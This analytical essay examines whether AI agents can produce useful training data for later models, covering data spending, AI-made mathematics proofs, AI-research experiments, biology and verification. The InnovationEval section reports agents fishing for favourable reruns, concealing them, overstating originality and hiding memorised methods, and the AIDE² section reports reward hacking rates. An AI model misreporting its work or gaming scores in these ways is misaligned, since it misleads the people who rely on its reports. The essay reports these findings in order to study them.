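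This mostly casts doubt on the premise that agents can do sound research, because an agent that trusts a misleading literature will plan poor experiments. The essay's claim that people are creative and AIs are not has aged badly, but its figures about publishing don't depend on how good the AI is. Supporters of automation can fairly cite those figures too, because an automated laboratory can record every failure and repeat a doubtful measurement. Codon itself expected automation to produce the large, reliable datasets that biology lacks.

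### Buying what is left

People who think research data is unnecessary can accept all five premises. They reject an underlying assumption, that developers have no alternative to such data.

Ferguson and Levin make this case by comparing data to oil. Before the 1973 embargo, oil was cheap and producers used only the wells that were easy to reach. Higher prices then made it worth drilling deeper and fracking shale. They think AI companies have likewise used only the cheapest data, and will pay for more expensive data once models can do professional work that customers value.

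Ferguson and Levin cite estimates that search engines can't reach 96% to 99.8% of online data, including company databases, legal documents and medical records. About 90% of the collections at the Smithsonian and at Britain's National Archives exist only on paper or as objects. Ferguson and Levin think the largest untapped source may be information that nobody records, such as the movements of a surgeon's hands. By 2024, OpenAI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on data licences.

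The comparison with oil works better for price than for content. A barrel of oil is about as useful whichever well it comes from, but a strong model may learn very little from another million invoices. An archive also contains only what people have already written down. Ferguson and Levin do not oppose AI-made data, which they compare to the alternative energy that is gradually replacing oil.

Skeptics also expect models to need less data as their reasoning improves, since models now learn several orders of magnitude less efficiently than people do. As a rough comparison, someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20, or roughly 270 million tokens. Llama 3's training set was about 55,000 times as large. This somewhat overstates the gap, because people also learn from seeing and touching things. If developers could close even part of it, the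 existing stock of text would last much longer. But more efficient learning would also help automated research, because models could learn more from a laboratory's few expensive measurements.

### Ordinary work

Another version of this view is that models lack data on ordinary jobs, which people who do those jobs can supply. Mercor hires professionals to make training data for AI companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that no model inherently has: how to do a task, and how a particular company wants it done. Neither is a scientific discovery, so an agent could learn a great deal about superconductors without learning how a given insurer wants its claims filed.

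Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 sets of AI tests to official descriptions of American jobs, and finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. But Mercor makes money by filling such gaps. The map also includes only public tests that models have not yet mastered, so it is weak evidence of what developers have in their private training data.

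There is a better reason why developers still need people. As 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains, a computer can check if a program runs, but no objective test can tell if a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for professionals to write such tests. The Chinese news site follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her marketing work to AI and then took a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were each doing the following:

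1. Write a question that a user might ask a chatbot.
2. Write an ideal answer.
3. List in detail what makes the answer ideal.

Each question took hours. A model can then grade other answers against the list, so one person's work can score any number of attempts.

People also build environments for office work. Barber and Denain (2026), who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to summarise revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a correct one. Interviewees consistently said that a good environment must above all be hard to cheat. In one kind of programming task, for example, a model can look up a later version of the code, which already contains the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

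### What developers spend on people

Developers appear to be spending more on human work, when they should be spending less if AI-made data could replace it. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, relays rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies were spending over $10 billion a year on human-made data, most of it from about five companies.

The clearest figures for 2026 are for Mercor. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its revenue in the first half of the year was 70% higher than in all of 2025, so its annual rate more than tripled. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its annualized revenue had reached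 $2 billion by June. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion.

Figures for what individual developers spend are much less reliable. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog relays a plan for OpenAI to increase its spending on experts and environments eightfold between 2025 and 2030. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts its actual spending far lower. By comparison, the computing figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) comes from the company's own filing.

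| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All developers on human-made data, 2025 | over $10 billion | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor's gross revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | The Information |
| OpenAI on experts and environments, planned for 2025 | about $1 billion | ForkLog |
| OpenAI on experts and environments, planned for 2030 | $8 billion | ForkLog |
| Anthropic on environments, per year | tens of millions of dollars | Wing VC |
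| OpenAI on computing for research and development, projected for 2026 | about $19 billion | Barber and Denain |
| Anthropic on computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | EconoTimes |

OpenAI's computing figure was about half as large in 2025, so its planned spending on experts and environments was roughly a tenth of what it spent on computing for research. The cost of people is growing but still small.

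The price of a single task shows how both kinds of spending can grow together. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put it at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a startup in this business, estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing while a model practises the task. Because the model writes all the attempts, AI-made data already makes up most of the data at this stage of training, but people write the tasks and decide what counts as success. Developers can also use the successful attempts as synthetic data for an earlier stage.

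Human and AI-made data are also hard to separate. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is difficult to be sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs". Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though the salary figure excludes contractors' pay. Some of what developers pay for human expertise probably buys text that a model wrote and a person checked.

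Spending across fields also fits the middle claim. Developers spent first on mathematics and programming, spending on office work is now growing quickly, and one interviewee thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. This is roughly what we would expect if developers needed fewer people wherever a computer can check the answer. But a founder gave Barber and Denain another explanation, which is that mathematics tasks are easy to make and what a model learns from them carries over less well to other work. If the founder is right, training the successor on many new theorems is unlikely to make it better at everything.

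Supporters reply that this spending doesn't show that research data would be useless, because developers buy human work mainly to teach models what people already know how to do. A surgeon can show a model how to remove a gallbladder, for example, but can't tell it whether an untested drug works. At least one major developer, Anthropic, seems to agree that buying expertise is not enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve their successors. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

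## How good automated research is so far

AI agents can produce useful training data for their successors only if their research is worth learning from. They can now clearly do such research in mathematics. Their record in AI research is mixed, and there is much less evidence either way in biology, medicine and economics.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved in September that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting longer, thinner and faster,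 while its total energy stays finite.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, fewer than the 158 billion estimated above. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

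By OpenAI's account the agents did the mathematics, but its staff managed the project fairly closely:

1. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others tried to prove that it can break down.
2. They also set some easier problems. One was a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours.
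3. They took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them the Euler solution.
4. They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help.

People therefore chose the question, decided which lines of work to drop and spread good ideas, as the head of a laboratory would. Credit is also disputed. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours of work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was public.

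### Hundreds of proofs from single prompts

A month later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. These results had needed much less management. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, who audited the release within four days, very roughly estimate that the average result used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

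The audit, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), gives a good idea of how many attempts succeeded:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Some result published | 372 |
| Solved in full, according to OpenAI | about 234 |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 |
| Result repaired by October 10 | 14 |
| Result withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |

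The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, which is a remarkable rate for major open problems, though it produced nothing OpenAI chose to publish on the rest. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal for new mathematics, so 14 repairs in four days isn't a bad sign. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

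Some of the results are extremely good. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the interesting ones all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis puts them all on its centre line. Before October, nobody could rule out more than a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model ruled out the outer eighth on each side, in a 199-page paper with a complete Lean proof. (This one took more than the standard three hours.)

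In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which collected reactions that week, the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". Another contributor, Roman Sauer, recognised one of his own techniques, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, in two of the solutions. He considers the two problems as far apart as problems can be, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had therefore learned the technique from people but applied it to problems where it had not been used before.

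The declaration in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) criticises how AI companies are behaving but says that models can now solve major open problems in many fields. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal signed it before the October release.

### How widespread the results are

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is getting such results too, not just OpenAI. It settled whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer would need. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, who raised the problem, had already shown that it can't if a certain statement about polynomials is true.

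The statement can be pictured with a dial connected to a very large number of on-off switches. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the dial's reading varies a fair amount as the switches change, one switch must make a noticeable difference by itself, however many switches there are. An ordinary computer can look at that switch first, then at the next most influential one, and soon predict the reading well. PSI's proof shows that the most influential switch has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶, where *d* is the polynomial's degree (the largest number of switches that act together in any one term).

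PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and while doing so it improved the result twice. The proof draws on earlier ideas from several mathematicians.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he hadn't yet understood the AI's proof of the conjecture but believed it because there was a Lean certificate and human experts had already read and understood the proof. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case in August, wrote an explanation for other researchers. Aaronson doesn't know how much credit is due to PSI's system and how much to the model inside it. The division matters for training because a successor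 can learn from the traces of such a run, but the software around the model stays with whoever wrote it.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, to check whether the successes that companies publicise overstate AI's overall effect. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy use of AI.

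Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of what people had produced over the previous decade. They also made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. These figures are evidence against another suspicion, that AI mostly finds counterexamples. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through enough cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case and usually needs more insight.

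The pace increased again in November. On the 20th, Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with unreleased Claude models. A few days later, OpenAI proved exactly how the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). For grids with *n* rows and columns, the best possible method takes about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*³ for the method taught in school. Aaronson was most surprised by the half of the proof that shows no faster method is possible, because he had expected this to be about as hard as some of the most famous problems in computer science.

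People are still involved in nearly all of this work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. In the cases described here, people also chose the main problems, so the research was a little short of fully automated. Agents do refine questions, since no one told OpenAI's agents to look for a stretching vortex. But they have mostly worked on problems that mathematicians posed over many decades, and they are now running out of the best-known ones.

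### AI research: a weak start

The evidence that agents can do good research is so far weaker in AI than in mathematics. Agents seem like they should do nearly as well in AI research, because everything happens on a computer and most experiments end in a score.

The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI and several universities described in *Nature* in March 2026, comes up with a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as planned.

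This was the first fully AI-written paper to pass such a review, but the standard was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. With three average papers, an author would expect about two acceptances and would have a 97% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

The people running the test also chose the three papers from a larger set the system had written. So the result shows that AI could write a passable workshop paper in early 2025, but it is very weak evidence of how good AI's best work is now.

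Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a newer and harder test. It measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method using 3,000 hours on AI chips, equivalent to running one chip for about four months.

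Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

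Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which raises results because scores vary by chance. If a method does nothing, and its score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's didn't mention its reruns. Both agents also presented their methods as more original than they were.

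For training data, the false claims are a bigger problem than the poor results. A successor can learn from an honest report of a failed method, but a report that describes a useless method as an improvement would teach it something false about machine learning. Reading the reports would not be enough to tell the two kinds apart, since Owen and Bye had to check the runs themselves.

The test covers a single human method, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Two newer models also tried the task, but both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it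 the paper's text. This suggests that the agents had trouble implementing a complicated idea as well as coming up with one.

### AI research: an agent that improves an agent

A more successful experiment gave agents a narrower job. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI describe AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code. AIDE² changes the software that controls which ideas the agent follows up, what it remembers and how it checks its work, but not the model inside the agent.

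AIDE² has two loops. In the inner one, a research agent tries to improve some piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed budget. It sees a public score while it works. The system then grades the result on private data that the agent never sees. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of all earlier versions, rewrites the research agent and has it graded on the same tasks. The grade of a version *a* is its average private score over *T* tasks:

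*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) × (sum of the private scores)

The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The budget is fixed, so a version can't raise its grade by spending more, and tricks that raise only the public score do little to help.

In an eight-day run without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs also made progress but kept only two and four rewrites, so the first was the best of the three.

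The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of the largest gains was in weather forecasting, which was nothing like the tasks the system had used. This is good evidence that the improvements were real.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often the agents engaged in reward hacking, which means raising their scores without doing what the task was meant to achieve. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate fell from 55% for the first version to 32% for the later one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The drop is encouraging because the system had never selected for honesty. Still, an agent that cheats in about a third of its attempts produces many traces that a developer wouldn't want.

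People did more in this experiment than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests. They chose the tasks, wrote the scoring and set the rule for keeping a rewrite. They also built the outer agent that proposed the rewrites, which ran on a stronger model than the agents it rewrote. When the researchers put one of the improved agents in that role, it also found improvements. But the results were too noisy to show whether it was better than the human-built agent, and more runs were too expensive.

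The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. In InnovationEval, agents had to come up with a new idea, each test took a long time, and the agents reported their own results. In AIDE², agents had to improve code, which was graded on private data. Agents seem to be good at improving something when another program grades it, and much less reliable when they grade it themselves.

### Biology and medicine

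In biology, agents mostly suggest what to test and people do the testing. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, generates hypotheses, has copies of the model criticise and rank them, and gives scientists the best ones. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked it for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of drug target, and the group tested drugs against them on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs for two of the three reduced the scarring, while drugs for two targets Peltz had chosen himself did not.

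Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist chose worked in laboratory tissue, and neither of the specialist's two did. That is a good result, but the sample is far too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than a specialist. The system was also finding new uses for existing drugs, and one of the two that worked is an approved cancer treatment. Most drugs that work in laboratory tissue later fail in patients.

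Robin, a system that the research organisation FutureHouse described in 2025, took a larger part in the research. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed drugs and experiments, people carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. It eventually recommended ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil made cells from the back of the eye better at clearing away debris, which may or may not improve patients' sight.

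The most useful numbers come from Kosmos, a system from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, because scientists checked its reports claim by claim. Kosmos starts with a dataset and a goal that a person supplies. It then works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and writing about 42,000 lines of analysis code. Scientists checked 102 statements from its reports in 2025:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
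|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable in its interpretations, which were its most original statements. Anyone can check a calculation by rerunning the code, or a citation by looking up the paper, but checking an interpretation, such as a claim that a protein causes a disease and isn't merely present in it, takes a new experiment or an expert's judgement. Only about 19 of the statements were interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could easily be 40% or 75%. The figures are also a year old, and current models would probably do better. But it makes sense that accuracy would vary with the kind of statement in this order, and the order is likely to hold for longer than the exact figures.

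### Economics

The evidence in economics is even thinner. *AI Agents for Economic Research*, a 2025 guide by University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, shows economists how to build agents that search the literature, download data, and write and debug statistical code, even if they can't program. The guide establishes that agents can do most of the routine steps of an empirical paper, but it doesn't test whether the resulting papers are any good.

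In this field, even flawless code can produce a wrong conclusion. An agent studying how a higher minimum wage affects employment, for example, has to decide which regions to compare, which years to include and what else to adjust for, and several reasonable choices may give different answers. Fishing for a good result, as the agents in InnovationEval did, is also easier here, because trying another set of choices takes seconds.

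*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a social science paper, looks for signs that inventions and other discoveries have sped up since January 2026. Agents collected all the data and did all the analysis. The researchers audited the work as best they could and warned readers that mistakes probably remain.

### Why a computer check makes such a difference

Agents do best in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems chosen for this property. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, where any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a program can check one in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

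Automatic checks help in three ways. Developers can use them in reinforcement learning, so models get more practice in fields that have such checks. Agents can use them while working to catch a mistake before building on it. They can also be used to sort the finished results, which probably matters most for making training data.

To see why sorting matters, suppose that agents succeed in a fraction *p* of their attempts. A judge accepts all the good results but also lets through a fraction *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted results that are actually good is:

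*p* / (*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

OpenAI's model got a result on about 9% of its October problems. If a proof checker accepts no false proofs, everything it accepts is good. At a 9% success rate, about 91% of what a judge accepts is good if it lets through 1% of the bad results. A judge that lets through 10% of them would still be quite a good reviewer, but only about half of what it accepts would be good.

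Agents don't have to be reliable to be useful in mathematics. A success rate of 9%, or even 1%, is enough if a developer can pay for the attempts, because failed attempts use only computing power. In biology, an agent with a 9% success rate would give a laboratory about ten bad ideas to test for each good one.

Even a proof checker can't catch every error. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but a person or a model had to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation could be wrong. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a wrong translation varies a lot. It is low for the result on the zeta function, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

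Mistranslating a problem into a formal statement probably does less harm in training than in mathematics. If the statement is slightly off, mathematicians have a proof of the wrong theorem, but the proof is still valid, and a model can learn valid reasoning from it. The harm would come from the accompanying manuscript, from which the model would learn that a problem is solved when it isn't.

Errors can also spread from one result to another. OpenAI's 62-page solution to a famous problem about equations (a version of Hilbert's tenth problem) depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. If either result is wrong, the solution may fail too. A successor trained on all three would then learn the mistake more than once.

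### More papers, and thinner ones

The typical AI-assisted paper may have become worse, even as the best results have become more impressive. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, a record at the time.

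Most of those papers aren't automated research. Many come from people who used AI to write faster, and some of the growth would have happened anyway. But the complaint is relevant to training data, because a thin paper can be entirely correct. It might report that a known method also works on one more dataset, which a strong model could have guessed. A developer who filters only for accuracy will keep papers like this even though they add very little.

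In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a much stronger objection, directed at OpenAI's October release rather than at thin papers. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes part of mathematics through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and use it. They now say that publishing hundreds of dense proofs at once pollutes the field, because people have too little attention to sort the valuable ones from the rest.

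This is somewhat persuasive as a point about human mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was far more enthusiastic about the release, but he too thought it important to keep human understanding at the centre. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected useful applications to follow if mathematicians came to understand their new ideas.

Like the "proof indigestion" that Luong warns of, it is less of a problem for training. But the social process also produces things that would be useful in training. When the four experts rewrote PSI's proof, they presumably made it shorter and clearer, and showed which of its ideas matter. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is elegant or whether the theorem is important.

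### How much a developer could use without human checking

In mathematics, the October results with a complete Lean proof are the safest to use without human checking. About 156 of about 4,000 problems, or 4%, had such a result. Another 5% had a published result without a complete formal proof. Within four days, readers and OpenAI found 17 results that needed to be repaired or withdrawn. If all 17 lacked a complete formal proof, they make up 8% of that group, and there are probably more to find. OpenAI plans to add formal proofs as it obtains them, so the share of problems with results in the safest group should grow.

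The share is about as low for research traces. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, about 96% of what the model wrote in October came from projects without a fully checked result. OpenAI has published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't judge how much of that work is sound.

| Output | Share that passed | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October problems | 4% | Lean |
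| Rewrites by AIDE² | 7% | Scores on private data |
| Methods in InnovationEval's main test | 0 of 2 | Human reviewers |
| All statements by Kosmos | 79% | Scientists |
| Interpretations by Kosmos | 58% | Scientists |

Kosmos has by far the highest figures in the table, but its reports are harder to use because a scientist has to check every statement to find the fifth that are wrong. If errors are independent, a report with 20 statements has about a 1% chance of being entirely correct (0.794²⁰). The 4% from October needs no such checking, because a computer has already separated it from the other 96%. On present evidence, without human checking, a developer could use a few percent of the output in mathematics and in code with private tests, and almost none of the conclusions in biology, medicine or economics.

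## Whether data made by models can teach a model anything new

Even if a developer can use only a few percent of what agents produce, that fraction may be worth having if it contains something the successor doesn't already know. Critics such as Listgarten hold that a model's output contains no more information than went into the model. The theorem behind this view is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to.

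### The data processing inequality

The theorem is about a chain, *X* → *Y* → *Z*. *X* is some fact about the world, *Y* is data about that fact, and *Z* is anything that someone makes from *Y* without looking at the world again. For a language model, *Y* is the training data and *Z* is the text it writes. The theorem is:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

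Suppose chemists think a certain compound is equally likely to superconduct or not, so settling the question would take one bit of information. A laboratory tests the compound and publishes a report. Such reports are right 90% of the time, so this one supplies 0.53 bits. A model then summarises the report but gets the result backwards one time in ten. The summary is right 82% of the time and supplies 0.32 bits. If the model writes a thousand summaries with independent mistakes, a reader can work out the report's result and recover the 0.53 bits. But no number of summaries will show whether the report was wrong. A test by a second laboratory would raise the total to 0.74 bits, because its result doesn't depend on the first report.

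Some people try to get around this. A few times a year, Listgarten's colleague Alyosha Efros, a computer vision researcher, hears from a physician who has fewer than 2,000 MRI images and wants a generative model to make more, and Efros says he now knows which doctors to avoid.

The inequality compares a model's output with the data it came from, not with the data its successor was trained on. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern points out that OpenAI says it has deleted the original training data for GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3's output may therefore reflect books that no later model was trained on. Users also give models private documents, parts of which end up in the models' output. Both kinds of output can contain information that is new to a successor, though somebody already knew it.

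### Learners with limited computing power

The theorem also assumes a reader who instantly sees every consequence of what they know. Such a reader learns nothing from "15,251 = 101 × 151", because the number already determines its factors, but most people do learn something. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules and became far better than any human by playing against itself, yet by the theorem's measure it learned almost nothing.

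Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with limited computing power. They consider all the programs that can predict a dataset within a fixed computing time, and choose the one that makes this total smallest:

length of the program + average number of bits needed to record the data using its predictions

A dataset's "epiplexity" is the structure that a learner can extract from it within a time limit. The rest of the information in the data still looks random to that learner. Both quantities depend on the time limit, and computation can increase both.

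They tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They did this for three rules, with 100 million tokens of data for each:

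| Rule | What happened in training | Structure to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result perfectly | Little |
| 30 | The model made no progress, because the result looked random | Almost none |
| 54 | The model kept improving as it used more computing power | A lot |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the computation used to make synthetic data is a poor guide to its value. A developer could spend heavily on computing and still produce data no more useful than the output of rule 30.

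Whether data teaches something new also depends on the learner. In another test with rule 54, some models could work through the steps one at a time. With enough computing power, they apparently found the simple rule and no longer needed the complicated patterns that weaker models had to learn. If this carries over to research data, a worked solution that teaches today's model a lot may teach its successor little, because the successor could do the calculation itself. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual, though, and expect that a learner with more computing power will normally find more structure in natural data.

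Even rearranging data can help. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to infer the moves from the final position. Models trained on it did about as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the first format, and were much better at judging which side was ahead, even though both formats contain the same information in the traditional sense. But epiplexity only measures how much structure a model picks up, and that structure may be useless for the task a developer cares about.

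Gwern makes a similar argument with Stockfish, a strong chess program. A developer can have Stockfish play many games and train a language model on the records. The model then plays fast chess fairly well without searching through possible moves. Everything in the records follows from the rules of chess, so the model gains only the benefit of computation that Stockfish has already done.

### What a checker adds

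A verifier contributes something too, even if it only accepts or rejects answers. As with OpenAI's October problems, the value of what it keeps depends on how many wrong answers it lets through. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a certain kind of question and gets 10 right. A perfect checker keeps only those 10. A checker that also passes 5% of the wrong answers keeps 4.5 of those on average, so 10 out of 14.5, or about 69%, of the kept data is right. That share falls quickly as the questions get harder:

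| Share of attempts that are right | Share of kept data that is right, perfect checker | Share of kept data that is right, checker that passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 69% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |

This is a serious problem because a successor has the most to learn from questions that the present model hardly ever gets right. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the 69% to 98% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two language models trained on much the same text probably would not.

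A checker supplies only a small amount of information. In the example, each verdict from the perfect checker supplies 0.47 bits on average, so 100 verdicts supply 47 bits. The same number from the careless checker supplies 34 bits. Gwern gives a similarly small figure of at most 10 bits for a person's choice of one output out of 1,024. Each attempt may be thousands of tokens long, but the checker's few bits are about which attempts are right, which the model could not reliably judge.

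A checker can only select from the attempts a model produces. If none of them is correct, even a perfect checker rejects them all, leaving no correct attempts for the model to learn from.

### Model collapse

People who doubt that models can learn from their own output often cite "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on text generated by the previous one. They found that models first forget rare things, and that their output eventually becomes narrow and looks little like the original data.

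Chance is the main reason rare information disappears when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose one text in a dataset of 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later generation can learn about it from these texts. By the fifth generation, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73%. Models that learn the proportions imperfectly lose even more.

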